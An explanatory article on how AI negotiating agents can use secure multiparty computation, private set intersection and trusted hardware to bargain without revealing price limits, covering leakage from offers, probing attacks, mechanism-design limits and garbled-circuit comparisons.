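# Cryptographic and trusted-hardware protocols that let AI agents negotiate without revealing secrets

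## The problem and the three kinds of tool

Privacy-preserving negotiation lets two parties find out whether they can agree, and sometimes on what terms, without showing each other the private facts that determine this. The methods come from cryptography and processor design, and most are older than today's AI. They matter to AI because people and companies have begun to send agents to bargain for them. An agent, in this sense, is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that negotiates on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal.

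Agents acting for different principals often get stuck on questions whose answers depend on information that at least one side would rather keep private. They may need to know whether their price limits overlap, whether their customer lists share a name, or whether an invention that one side has not yet disclosed is worth buying. Secure multiparty computation, private set intersection and trusted execution environments are three kinds of tool for answering such questions without disclosing that information to the other side.

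### How open bargaining gives a price limit away

A price limit, which economists call a reservation price, is the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. As a running example, consider a sale in which prices are whole numbers from 0 to 127. The seller needs at least 100 and the buyer will pay at most 120, so any price from 100 to 120 suits both, and they have a gain of 20 to divide. Neither of them knows this. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) points out that the parties to such a sale have to infer from the bargaining whether a workable price exists. The side whose agent states its limit first could lose the whole 20, because a buyer's agent that hears 100 has no reason to offer more, and a seller's agent that hears 120 can ask for exactly that.

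The agents therefore keep their limits private and exchange offers, but the offers reveal much of the secret. If the buyer's agent never exceeds its limit, an offer of 110 proves that the limit is at least 110. The pattern of offers can reveal more. Suppose the buyer's agent opens at 80 and in each round closes half the remaining distance to its limit, offering 80, 100, 110 and 115. The steps halve from 20 to 10 to 5, so the offers approach 120. A seller's agent that suspects this rule can calculate the limit after the third offer. Although it would have accepted 100, it now has good reason to hold out for a price near 120. A refusal is weaker evidence, since an agent may turn down a price it could accept, but a seller that still refuses 95 as the deadline approaches probably has a limit above 95.

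Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, tested how well an observer can infer a hidden budget from the offers in a negotiation. Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations with budgets between $2,000 and $8,000 and trained three standard prediction programs on the record of offers. The programs estimated the budget to within 5% of the range in 82 to 83% of cases, compared with about 10% for always guessing the middle. These results overstate how well the attack would work on real agents, which are less regular. The simulated bargainers followed a fixed formula whose last offer equals the budget, so a negotiation that runs to the end reveals it. Adding random noise to the offers cut the programs' success rate to between 33 and 40%, still well above guessing, and reduced the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 97.0% to 90.4%. Encrypting the budget would not have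 prevented the leak, because the programs inferred it from the offers.

Language-model agents already make such estimates routinely. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, built AgenticPay, a set of 160 buying and selling tasks in which each agent is told to keep its own price limit confidential. Before every public message, the agent writes a private note with its estimate of the other side's limit, its confidence in that estimate, a guess at the other side's tactics and a plan for its next move. When the researchers removed the note from agents built on Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, a deal-quality score fell from 30.9 to 27.4 out of 100 in two-party bargaining, and from 23.2 to 17.5 in larger markets. The score rewards deals that serve both sides, and the note contains a plan as well as an estimate, so the drop does not measure exploitation.

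Strong bargainers also draw out the information through their offers. In a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five leading models, Bergemann and colleagues found that the best results were associated with opening far from one's own limit and conceding slowly. A seller that lowers a high price step by step tests the buyer's limit, because a buyer with a high limit can settle early and pay more.

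Today's models do not always make good use of what they learn. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, had 13 models bargain with a simulated counterpart and report each round what they believed about its price limit, urgency and bargaining stance. For every leading model, the combined error in these beliefs stayed flat or grew over ten rounds, mostly because the models misjudged the stance. The researchers then told some models the truth. Grok 4.20 closed nearly all of the gap between its results and the best play the researchers could compute, whereas GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, closed only 2% of its gap. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) likewise cautions that current language-model counterparts often fail to exploit a limit they know. A leaked price limit may therefore cost a principal less at present than it could. This protection is weak, however, because the offers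 stay on record, the next model may read them better, and a counterpart can give them to a plain statistical program of the kind that Rani used.

### Secrets that lose their value once shown

An invention can lose nearly all its value when it is revealed, while a price limit loses only some. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem, now called Arrow's disclosure paradox, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). A buyer cannot tell what a piece of information is worth without seeing it, but a buyer who has seen it already has it and need not pay. Arrow added that the paradox would vanish if the seller could keep full property rights in the use of the information, but that the law can provide only part of this protection. Putting information to productive use reveals some of it, employees carry it from firm to firm, and it is very hard to define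 one item of information precisely enough to distinguish it from similar items. A buyer who cannot inspect the information may judge it by what similar information has usually been worth, which undervalues anything unusually good. A buyer's use of disclosed information without paying for it is called expropriation.

### The ideal intermediary

An ideal intermediary would remove both difficulties. This is an imaginary third party who takes both secrets, works out the agreed answer, returns only that answer, and never leaks, errs or takes sides. In the running example, it receives 100 from the seller and 120 from the buyer and replies "yes, a deal exists". Szabo (1997), in *The God Protocols*, pictured it as a deity who is on everybody's side. He gave almost the same example, in which one party submits a bid, the other submits an asking price, and a program with a single instruction reports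 whether the bid is higher.

Human brokers, lawyers and escrow agents do a version of this job, but they sometimes gossip, take bribes or lose their files. Cryptographers use the ideal intermediary as a standard of comparison. A protocol counts as secure if an attacker can do no more harm than they could have done with the ideal intermediary in its place. People who know no cryptography can apply this definition by first asking whether they would want a perfectly honest third party to compute and reveal this answer. If they would not, no protocol will help. The ideal intermediary cannot check, for instance, whether 120 is really the buyer's limit, and it computes its answer from whatever number it receives. It also brings no judgment of its own. Szabo counted this among the limits of the approach, because a protocol carries out only what its designers specified and so cannot replace a mediator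 valued for insight.

How hard it is to match the ideal depends on what the other party might do, and cryptographers work mainly with two assumptions. An honest-but-curious party follows every step of the protocol but keeps all the messages it receives and tries to infer more from them than it should. A malicious party may break the rules in any way. In the running example, a malicious buyer might rewrite its software to send messages designed to trick the seller's agent, or disconnect after getting the answer but before the seller gets one. Protection against malicious parties usually requires more computation and more messages. Two divisions of one company might accept the honest-but-curious assumption, but it is hard to justify between strangers with money at stake, because each principal controls the machine its agent runs on.

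### Three substitutes for the intermediary

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) is a cryptographic method that lets parties jointly compute a function of their secret inputs and learn only its output. In the classic example, posed by the computer scientist Andrew Yao in 1982, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their wealth. Comparing two secret price limits is the same problem. The parties exchange messages that are meaningless to anyone who lacks the other half of the calculation, and the answer emerges only at the end. According to *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025), a principal must trust mathematical assumptions, the parties' refusal to collude, or both. The mathematical assumptions are typically that certain problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. Collusion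 is a worry when three or more parties take part. With only two, the choice of protocol depends on whether the other side is at worst curious or may be malicious. The drawback of MPC is the amount of computation and communication it requires. In the late 1990s Szabo reported that such a computation could need one network message for a single arithmetic step. Protocols have become far faster since, but the work still grows with the size of the calculation, so comparing two small numbers is easy while running a large language model this way is far harder.

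Private set intersection (PSI) is a protocol that lets two parties learn which entries their secret lists share, and nothing about the other entries beyond what they have agreed to reveal, such as how many there are. Two companies considering a partnership could have their agents find the customers they have in common while keeping the rest of each list private. The ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, classes PSI as a form of secure multiparty computation in *Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs)* (2023), so a principal must likewise trust the mathematics and some limit on how the other party behaves. PSI has its own name and literature because matching lists is such a common task, and a protocol designed only for this task can be much more efficient than a general one.

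A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a processor, designed so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter its memory. Both sides first check an attestation, a statement that identifies the program running inside and is signed with a key held in the hardware. They then send the program their secrets over encrypted connections. The program can work on the secrets unencrypted and at close to ordinary speed, so it can be far more elaborate than anything practical in MPC, and can even include a language model that reads documents and argues about them. But the principal has to trust the company that made the chip, the chip's isolation and the program itself, without a mathematical proof to rely on. Shumailov and colleagues single out side channels, physical traces such as the time a calculation takes, which can leak secrets from the hardware even when the code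 is sound.

ARIA, a British public research funder, says in *Scaling Trust* (2026) that secure hardware is already practical but gives weaker guarantees, while cryptographic tools are not yet practical for many applications. It suggests hardware for interactions where little money is at risk. For higher stakes, it prefers cryptography wherever the computation is light or the parties can tolerate the overhead. By that reasoning, the price comparison in the running example should use cryptography even if the sum is large, because the computation is tiny. The choice is much harder for evaluating an invention, because the stakes may be high, which favours cryptography, but the computation is heavy, which favours hardware.

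### What "private" can promise

People who call these tools private may mean any of three guarantees, and a tool that provides one can fail completely to provide another.

One promise is to hide the inputs while the computation runs. The ICO calls this input privacy and says both MPC and TEEs provide it. In the running example, neither the buyer nor whoever operates the computers sees the seller's 100 during the computation.

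According to the ICO, neither MPC nor TEEs provide output privacy, which means limiting what the result reveals. Once the buyer learns that a deal exists, it knows that the seller's limit is 120 or less, and a fuller answer, such as a settlement price, would tell it more. Output leakage is what a party can infer about the other's secret from the permitted result. Better cryptography cannot prevent it, because even an ideal intermediary would leak exactly as much. The parties can instead choose a less revealing answer or use differential privacy, which adds measured amounts of random noise to results. The ICO lists differential privacy as the reverse of the other tools because it protects outputs but leaves inputs exposed to whoever adds the noise.

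The remaining promise is enforced non-use, a technical guarantee that information shown for evaluation cannot be kept or used if no deal follows. Without it, a buyer's agent could inspect an invention, decline it and keep the memory, and its principal could build the invention next month. This could happen even if the session kept out every outsider and the only message to leave it was the word "no". ARIA describes something close to enforced non-use called verifiable forgetting, in which agents agree on what information may be retained and for how long, and receive proof of deletion. ARIA offers this as an example of a contract that its programme might make possible, which suggests that much remains to be built. A TEE offers a possible starting point, since a program can erase its working memory before the session closes. MPC has no equivalent for the answer itself, because nobody can take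 back an output that a person has read. Enforced non-use hardly matters for a one-off price comparison, but the sale of an undisclosed invention depends on it.

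## Deciding what the result may reveal

Before two principals choose between cryptography and secure hardware, they must choose a function, meaning the exact question the protocol will answer and the form of the answer. Lindell and Pinkas (2009), in *Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining*, separate this choice from the problem of computing the function securely. Even a perfectly secure protocol lets the parties learn anything they can deduce from its answer. Suppose two parties hold equally large sets of numbers and want the median of the combined set. If the median is smaller than every number in one party's set, that party learns that all the other party's numbers are smaller than its own.

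### What one answer gives away

Suppose the principals in the running example want a fair price and choose the midpoint between their limits. The ideal intermediary returns 110. The buyer then computes the seller's exact limit, 2 × 110 − 120 = 100, and the seller finds the buyer's 120 in the same way. If they close the deal at 110, the leak harms the next sale rather than this one, because a buyer who returns for a second batch knows that 100 is enough.

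A plain yes or no usually reveals much less, though a failed negotiation can reveal far more than a successful one. For the buyer, "yes, a deal exists" rules out only the seven values from 121 to 127 and leaves 121 candidates for the seller's limit. "No" would have left only those seven. Information theory measures the difference in bits, where one bit halves a set of equally likely candidates. If all 128 values were equally likely at the start, "yes" gives the buyer about 0.08 of a bit and "no" about 4.2 bits.

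How much a result leaks depends on what the listener already believed. *Belief in Information Flow* illustrates this with an attacker who thinks a password is probably A. The attacker learns little if A is confirmed and much more if it is rejected, because a rejection overturns the belief. The figures above therefore hold only for a buyer who starts with no idea of the seller's limit, and a designer rarely knows what the other side believes.

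Some information escapes before any computation starts, so no choice of function can hide it. Nagafuchi's *Sealed Trade Protocol*, a design for AI agents that bargain inside TEEs, points out that a buyer who contacts a patent's owner has already shown that the patent matters to it.

### Probing with false bids

The yes-or-no answer protects the seller only if the buyer enters its real limit and asks once. Lindell and Pinkas explain that, with an ideal intermediary, a party can cheat only through its choice of input. If it can ask repeatedly, that is enough to learn the whole secret. Suppose the buyer enters 63 and gets a "no", so the seller's limit lies between 64 and 127. It enters 95 and gets another "no", which leaves 96 to 127. The next answers are "yes" to 111, "yes" to 103, "no" to 99, "yes" to 101 and "yes" to 100, so the limit must be 100. Each answer halves the number of candidates,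 so seven questions are enough for 128 possible values and 20 are enough for a million.

In this technique, called probing, one side feeds the protocol false inputs, often repeatedly, to learn the other side's secret from the answers. It also works on private lists, where a made-up entry tests whether the other side holds it. Even a single false bid can help the bidder. A buyer that enters 105 instead of 120 and gets a "yes" knows that the seller will take 105 or less, and can hold to that figure in later bargaining.

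The one restriction secure protocols place on inputs is that each party must choose its own independently of the other's. According to Lindell and Pinkas, some encryption schemes let a bidder turn a rival's encrypted bid of $100 into a valid encrypted bid of $101 without learning the original amount. A protocol that meets the standard definition of security prevents this, but a party can still submit a false input.

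### Why honesty and full efficiency conflict

The principals might want a function that rewards honest reports, makes every worthwhile trade and never makes anyone trade at a loss. *SBBA* (2016), a paper on double auctions, gives a short argument that these demands conflict. Suppose the function sets a price of 110 when the seller honestly reports a limit of 100 and the buyer honestly reports 120. If the seller reports 115 instead, the function must still make the trade, because the reports still overlap. It must also set a price of at least 115, because a seller whose limit really was 115 would otherwise lose money. The seller therefore gains at least 5 by lying. The buyer has a similar reason to report less than 120, and any other price would leave at least one of them with a reason to lie.

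That argument gives the liar knowledge of the other side's limit. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved a similar result for parties who know only how likely each limit is. Their theorem has these conditions:

- The two limits are statistically independent.
- Each limit comes from a continuous range in which every value has positive probability density, and the two ranges overlap.
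- Both parties are risk-neutral, so they care only about their average gain.
- Either party may stay out if, knowing its own limit, it expects to lose.
- No outsider adds money.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the item changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither party can gain by changing only its own.

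The theorem covers any form of haggling, as well as sealed reports. Given any procedure and its equilibrium strategies, a broker could ask both parties for their limits in confidence, play their strategies for them and announce the result. Neither party would gain by lying, because the broker would then play a strategy meant for a different limit, which would serve that party no better than its own equilibrium strategy. A broker can therefore achieve any result that haggling can. This broker is the ideal intermediary, so the theorem limits every protocol that imitates one, however good the cryptography.

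Whether efficient trade is possible depends on how the two parties' limits are distributed. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a case in which the seller's limit is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, all equally likely. Offering both sides a price of 2 then produces every worthwhile trade, and neither side has a reason to lie. If the two limits are correlated, a rule can sometimes check one party's report against the other's, which may also make efficient trade possible.

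An outside subsidy also removes the conflict. Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, describes the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which the buyer pays the seller's limit and the seller receives the buyer's. In the running example, the buyer would pay 100 and the seller would receive 120. Neither can improve its own price by lying, but someone else has to supply the missing 20. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculated that when both limits are spread evenly over the same range, the smallest sufficient subsidy is a sixth of that range. On a scale from 0 to 128 that is 21.3, which equals the average gain from perfectly efficient trade.

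### Splitting the difference when both sides shade

The midpoint rule can still be useful if the parties expect each other to shade their bids. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed sealed offers that determine both whether a sale takes place and at what price. In the split-the-difference version, the item sells at the average of the two offers if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's. Suppose each side regards every limit from 0 to 128 as equally likely for the other, with fractions allowed. The equilibrium offers that Myerson and Satterthwaite report then become:

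- buyer's bid = ⅔ × buyer's limit + 10⅔
- seller's ask = ⅔ × seller's limit + 32

The buyer with a limit of 120 bids about 90.7, and the seller with a limit of 100 asks about 98.7, so the deal fails even though their limits overlap.

The formula sets the seller's ask below its limit of 100. This is harmless in equilibrium, because no buyer bids more than 96, so a seller that needs 100 cannot sell anyway. But if a buyer ignored the equilibrium and bid 99, the seller would trade at a loss. A principal should therefore have its agent ask 100, which loses nothing in equilibrium.

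Subtracting one formula from the other shows that a sale requires a gap of at least 32 between the limits, so this pair, with a gap of 20, makes no deal. About 56% of worthwhile deals go through. The ones that fail are the least valuable, so the equilibrium still realises 27/32 (about 84%) of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that when limits are evenly spread, no equilibrium of any other voluntary, unsubsidised bargaining game does better. Other distributions can be worse, but Hartline reports a 2026 proof that, if the limits are independent, the best rule designed for a known distribution always realises at least half of the possible gains.

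Shading the bids does not keep the limits secret. If the seller's limit were 60, it would ask 72, and the same buyer would pay about 81.3. The buyer doubles that price, subtracts its own bid to get 72, and reverses the seller's formula to get 60. The calculation works whenever the seller follows a rule that the buyer knows, and two agents built on the same model may well follow the same rule.

### A price that neither side can influence

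The parties have no reason to falsify their reports if the reports don't affect the price. A program can draw a price at random, ask each side in private whether it accepts, and announce a sale only if both do. A buyer with a limit of 120 would risk losing a profitable purchase by refusing 105, and would risk overpaying by accepting 125. Hagerty and Rogerson (1987), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms*, proved that posted prices of this kind are essentially the only mechanisms that give each trader a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the other side does. Their proof needed technical restrictions, which Čopič and Ponsatí (2016), in *Optimal robust bilateral trade*, removed for risk-neutral traders with continuous limits. For limits that move in steps, like the whole numbers in the running example, *Robust bilateral trade with discrete types* shows that posted prices are the only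 dominant-strategy mechanisms that also satisfy a maximality condition on trade.

A sale at a random price reveals little. If the draw is 105 and both accept, the buyer learns that the seller's limit is 105 or less, and the seller learns that the buyer's is 105 or more. After a failed draw, the program should keep the price hidden, because a buyer willing to pay 90 that saw a draw of 90 fail would know that the seller's limit was above 90.

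Drawing a price this way loses deals, because only 21 of the 128 possible draws, those from 100 to 120, give this pair a sale. Drawing again after each failure would bring more sales but remove the incentive to be honest, because the buyer could refuse 118 in the hope of getting 102 next time.

Choosing the price in advance can do better on average than drawing it at random. Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker point out in *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) that for any distribution of limits, some single price performs at least as well as a lottery over prices. With evenly spread limits, a fixed price of 64 realises 75% of the possible gains, while a uniform random draw realises 50%. But that price would never produce a sale between this buyer and this seller, and choosing it requires some knowledge of the market. Hartline describes a family of distributions for which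 even the best fixed price realises a share of the gains that approaches zero.

Another option is the random-proposer mechanism, which Hartline also analyses. A coin toss decides which side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If limits are evenly spread, a seller that needs at least 100 does best to ask 114, which a buyer with a limit of 120 accepts. That buyer does best to offer 60, which the seller refuses, so the pair trades half the time. Under any independent distribution of limits, the mechanism achieves at least half of what the best rule designed for that distribution would. Whoever sets it up does not need to know the distribution, but the proposer must know enough to choose a good offer. The offer also exposes the proposer's limit. A buyer that knows how the seller calculates can recover 100 from 114.

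The following comparison treats limits as evenly spread from 0 to 128 when averaging, and uses 100 and 120 for the pair.

| Rule | Does this pair trade? | Average share of possible gains | What a sale reveals to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, if both report honestly | Yes, at 110 | 100% | The seller's exact limit |
| Split the difference, equilibrium bids | No | 84% | The seller's exact limit, if the buyer knows its formula |
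| Random proposer | Half the time, at 114 | 75% | The exact limit if the seller proposed, otherwise an upper bound |
| Fixed price of 64 | No | 75% | The seller's limit is at most 64 |
| Random price | In 21 of 128 draws | About 50% | The seller's limit is at most the drawn price |

Two functions can also give the parties the same incentives and average payoffs while leaking different amounts of information. Čopič and Ponsatí describe a rule under which the parties trade at the midpoint of their limits, but only with a probability proportional to the gap between them. Each side again does best by reporting its limit honestly, and for every pair of limits its average payoff is the same as with a uniform random price. In the running example, both rules produce a sale about 16% of the time. The midpoint rule reveals the seller's exact limit whenever there is a sale, whereas the random price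 reveals only a bound on it. The random price is therefore the better choice for principals who care about privacy.

Babaioff and colleagues studied improving on posted prices by burning money, which means charging the buyer more than the seller receives and giving the difference to neither. They proved that for some distributions this can leave both traders better off by an arbitrarily large factor, while honesty remains a dominant strategy. But no mechanism of this kind guarantees a fixed share of the possible gains across all distributions, so a principal would need to know the market well before agreeing to one.

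An agent may also lie even when honesty is its best strategy. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran two language models through an auction designed to make truthful bidding optimal, with 30 trials for each model. One model bid its exact value every time. The other did so in only one trial (3.3%), although its bids were usually close. The sample is small, but the problem is easy to avoid. When the rules make honesty optimal, the principal can enter its limit directly into the protocol so that the model doesn't have to choose a bid.

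### Why counting bits does not measure harm

Principals might try to control output leakage with a budget, such as three bits per negotiation. Quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security, studies how to measure what a program's outputs reveal about its secret inputs. *When Not All Bits Are Equal*, by Alvim, Scedrov and Schneider, describes three traditional measures. Shannon entropy is roughly the average number of questions of the form "is the secret in this group?" that an attacker needs to find the secret, which is seven if the secret is one of 128 equally likely limits. Guessing entropy is the average number of single guesses needed, which is 64.5 for the same limits. The third measure is the chance of guessing the secret within a fixed number of tries.

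These measures can give conflicting results. Suppose half of all sellers in a market set their limit at the round figure of 100, and the other sellers' limits are spread evenly over the other 127 possible values. The Shannon entropy is about 4.5 bits, which suggests reasonable protection, but a buyer that guesses 100 is right half the time.

Even an exact count of leaked bits doesn't measure how useful they are to the buyer. If all 128 limits are equally likely, learning whether the seller's limit is odd or even gives the buyer exactly one bit, and so does learning whether it is above 63. The first bit is almost worthless in bargaining, while the second tells the buyer which half of the price range to bargain in. In *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012) instead measure a leak by what the attacker gains from it. Their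 method can give credit for a guess that is close to the secret or right about only a part or property of it. This suits price limits, since a buyer that knows the seller's limit to within two or three can bargain almost as well as one that knows it exactly.

Disclosing a single bit can do more harm than disclosing the price limit itself. A seller that must sell this month may have to accept almost any offer as the deadline approaches, so the answer to one yes-or-no question about its deadline may reveal everything it needs to hide. A budget of three bits would allow that answer and two more like it. Alvim, Scedrov and Schneider propose assigning a worth to each part of a secret according to the damage its disclosure would do. In their example, a bank record contains a ten-digit PIN and a ten-digit telephone number. The PIN should be assigned a high worth and the telephone number a low one,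 because the telephone number is public.

The worth assigned to a fact must also reflect what the fact predicts. If a postcode, a birth date and a gender together identify a person 60% of the time, their combined worth should be at least 60% of the worth of the identity. The completion date of a sale should be valued the same way, because a function that returns a price of 103 with payment due within ten days may reveal the seller's deadline, even though neither side entered it. Before agreeing to a function, a principal should list the facts whose disclosure would hurt most and check whether any possible output would let the other side infer them. Free text written by a language model is especially hard to check, because a single word can reveal one of those facts.

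### Remedies and what they cost

Limiting the number of questions is the most basic defence, because several of the others fail without it. A buyer that halves the range each time can narrow the seller's limit to 16 candidates with three questions, but only to 64 with one. This restriction hurts honest parties whose circumstances change, since a buyer whose budget rises from 95 to 120 after a "no" cannot try again. Enforcing it also depends on knowing who is asking. A company can return through a subsidiary, and a company that controls the machine running a TEE may be able to restart the session.

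A coarse answer reveals less than an exact one. If the protocol rounds the midpoint to the nearest ten, the answer of 110 leaves the buyer with 20 possible limits for the seller, from 90 to 109, instead of one. But a seller with a limit of 101 and a buyer with a limit of 104 have no multiple of ten between them, so their deal fails. Repeated questions can also defeat rounding. A buyer can lower its bid one step at a time until the answer drops from 110 to 100, then calculate the seller's exact limit from the bid at which the answer changed.

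Added noise makes individual answers deniable. If the protocol reverses its yes or no at random a quarter of the time, one answer can change the relative odds of any two candidate limits by at most a factor of three, the kind of guarantee that differential privacy provides. A prober then needs roughly 37 questions to recover a limit reliably, instead of the seven needed without noise. Each new answer weakens the guarantee because the factors multiply, so two answers can shift the odds ninefold. A quarter of honest parties also get the wrong answer. A false "yes" wastes their time, and a false "no" ends a negotiation that should have succeeded. Noise therefore makes more sense for statistics over many deals, where the errors average out, than for a single valuable sale.

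Binding bids make some false inputs expensive. If a "yes" obliges the buyer to purchase at the price it entered, the search described earlier stops at the third question. The buyer enters 63, then 95, then 111, and must pay 111 without learning that 100 would have been enough. It also cannot risk entering 127, which exceeds its own limit. But low bids remain safe, and a buyer that could start at 0 and raise its bid by one each time would pay exactly 100. Binding bids therefore also need a limit on the number of questions.

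They also do not stop a principal from misstating its limit at the outset. In Nagafuchi's design, each principal signs the terms its agent may accept, and the agent cannot go beyond them. Nagafuchi concedes that a buyer willing to pay $100,000 may still sign a maximum of $80,000, and that the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem applies fully to this step. A binding bid must also be unmistakable, because in free conversation it can be unclear whether a price is an offer, a hypothetical or a reference to the market. Bergemann and colleagues avoided this in their tournament by having agents make binding offers through one command and send ordinary messages through another.

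Nagafuchi proposes that parties back their commitments with deposits of 1% of the deal's value when they enter the market, 3% when negotiation starts and 10% when they agree. A party that cancels after negotiation has begun forfeits its deposit, half to the other side and half to an insurance pool. The deposits tie up capital, and because they are public and proportional to the deal's value, they reveal its approximate size to outsiders. They are also capped, at $5,000 for the negotiation stage, which is 0.05% of the price in a $10 million patent sale. A buyer could easily gain more than that by learning the seller's limit. Deposits can punish only behavior that others can detect, such as walking away from a signed deal, and a false bid looks like an honest one. The scheme remains untested for agents because the released software handles only settlement.

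Verifying inputs is one way to address false bids. A bank could sign a statement that the buyer has at least 120 available, and the protocol could check the signature without showing the statement to the seller. This would stop a buyer from probing with bids it could not afford. The check adds computation, and both sides must trust the issuer, which may learn that a deal is under way. This works best for facts that somebody already records, such as account balances, stock levels or customer contracts. No bank or auditor can certify that 120 is the most a buyer would pay, because the principal decides that figure and can change it.

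## Checking whether two price limits overlap with secure computation

Once two principals have agreed to learn only a yes-or-no answer, their agents can compute it with about a kilobyte of messages. The usual method for two parties is the garbled circuit, which Andrew Yao devised in the 1980s. One agent writes the question as a small circuit, encrypts it piece by piece and sends it to the other, which runs it without being able to read the values inside.

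### Writing the comparison as gates

A circuit is a fixed arrangement of gates, each of which takes two bits and produces one. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an XOR gate outputs 1 if the inputs differ. The buyer's limit of 120 is 1111000 in binary, and the seller's limit of 100 is 1100100.

The circuit compares the digits from lowest to highest and carries along one bit, c, which holds the answer so far. It starts with c = 1, because equal limits count as a deal. Where the buyer's digit x and the seller's digit y are the same, c stays as it is. Where they differ, c takes the value of x, because a higher digit outweighs all the lower ones together. One formula covers both cases:

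new c = x XOR ((x XOR c) AND (y XOR c))

In the running example, the two lowest digits match, so c remains 1. At the third digit the seller has a 1 and the buyer a 0, so c drops to 0. At the fourth and fifth digits the buyer has a 1 and the seller a 0, so c returns to 1. The top two digits match, so c ends at 1, which means a deal exists.

The formula contains one AND gate per digit, so the comparison needs seven AND gates. XOR gates add nothing to the size of the encrypted circuit, thanks to a technique that Kolesnikov and Schneider published in 2008.

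### Encrypting the gates and running them

Suppose the seller's agent builds the circuit. For every wire, which carries one bit between gates, it picks two random 128-bit keys, one to stand for 0 and one for 1. For each AND gate, it then writes a table with one row for each of the four input combinations. Each row holds the key for the correct output, encrypted under the two input keys for that combination. The seller's agent shuffles the rows and sends the tables to the buyer's agent. Anyone who holds one key for each input wire can decrypt exactly one row. Because the key in that row is a random string, the holder can't tell whether it stands for 0 or 1.

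The buyer's agent now needs one key for each input digit. The seller's agent can send the seven keys that stand for its own digits, 1100100. The buyer's digits are harder, because asking for the keys for 1111000 would reveal the buyer's limit. If the seller's agent instead sent both keys for each of the buyer's digits, the buyer's agent could run the circuit on all 128 possible limits and work out the seller's limit from where the answer changes.

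Oblivious transfer solves this problem by letting a receiver obtain one of two messages without the sender finding out which. In a version that Bellare and Micali published in 1989, the seller's agent announces a random number, and the buyer's agent must present two public encryption keys whose product is that number. The buyer's agent can create one public key together with its private key, but this choice fixes the other public key, and the agent has no practical way to find the private key for that one. The seller's agent encrypts the wire key for 0 under one public key and the wire key for 1 under the other. The buyer's agent can decrypt only the wire key encrypted under the public key it created. The seller's agent cannot tell which one that is, because both public keys look equally random.

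The buyer's agent uses the fourteen input keys to open one row in each table until it has a single final key. The seller's agent has told it which final key means "yes", so the buyer's agent knows the answer and reports it back.

Each gate's table has four rows of 16 bytes, or 64 bytes in total. The half-gates method, introduced by Zahur, Rosulek and Evans in 2015, reduces this to 32 bytes. It splits each AND gate into two simpler gates, and in each of these one party knows one of the inputs. Seven gates then take 224 bytes. The keys for the seller's digits add 112 bytes, and seven oblivious transfers add roughly 100 bytes each with modern elliptic-curve keys. Prices of up to a million would need twenty gates, or 640 bytes of tables. At these sizes the agents spend more time waiting for the network than computing.

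Each garbled circuit can be used safely only once. If the buyer's agent got keys for a second bid on the same circuit, it would hold both keys for some wires and could start to read the tables. The seller's agent therefore has to build a new circuit for each question, so it can count the questions by counting the circuits.

### What the proofs cover

The proof of security against an honest-but-curious buyer starts with the only two things the buyer would have after using the ideal intermediary, its own 120 and the answer "yes". From these, a program can produce a fake set of tables and keys that always leads to "yes". If the encryption is sound, no efficient test can tell the fake set from a real one. The real messages therefore contain nothing useful that the buyer could not have worked out from 120 and "yes". A similar argument protects the buyer from a curious seller, who sees only the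 oblivious transfers and the answer.

The basic protocol offers much less protection against a malicious seller. The seller's agent could encrypt a different circuit, such as one that outputs a single digit of the buyer's limit, and the buyer's agent couldn't tell because the encrypted tables would look just as random. In a subtler attack, the seller's agent supplies a worthless key for a 1 in the top digit of the buyer's limit. The buyer's agent then fails with an error if the limit is 64 or more and continues normally if it is lower, so the seller learns the digit from whether the run fails.

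The classic defence is cut-and-choose. The seller's agent prepares many encrypted copies of the circuit, the buyer's agent picks some at random and has them opened for inspection, and the two sides use the rest. Lindell showed in 2013 that about 40 copies are enough to limit the chance of undetected cheating to one in a trillion. The price comparison then needs about 9 kilobytes of tables, plus checks that the inputs are the same in every copy. This overhead is small enough that strangers have little reason to settle for the honest-but-curious version.

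Even a protocol with the stronger proof lets either side enter a false limit, as the ideal intermediary would. Two-party protocols of this kind also usually let one side get the answer and keep it from the other.

### When one side leaves with the answer

In the protocol above, the buyer's agent learns the result first and can disconnect before passing it on. The seller then has no answer and can't tell cheating from a network fault. If the agents start again after every fault, a buyer can probe the seller's limit with low bids and fake a crash after each "no". An agent should therefore count an interrupted session as a completed comparison whose result the other side has learned.

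Reversing the order would only give the advantage to the seller. Cleve proved in 1986 that, for some tasks, no number of extra messages can remove it. He studied two parties who don't trust each other and toss a coin by exchanging messages. After each message, each party has a result it would announce if the other quit. Before the exchange begins, these two results are independent, so they agree only half the time. By the end they must always agree. Somewhere in between, one party must get ahead of the other in learning the result, and a party that quits at the right moment can bias the toss. More rounds shrink the bias, roughly in proportion to one over their number, but never remove it. The same limit applies to any function that would yield a fair coin, such as the XOR of two secret bits, since both parties could enter random bits and treat the output as the toss.

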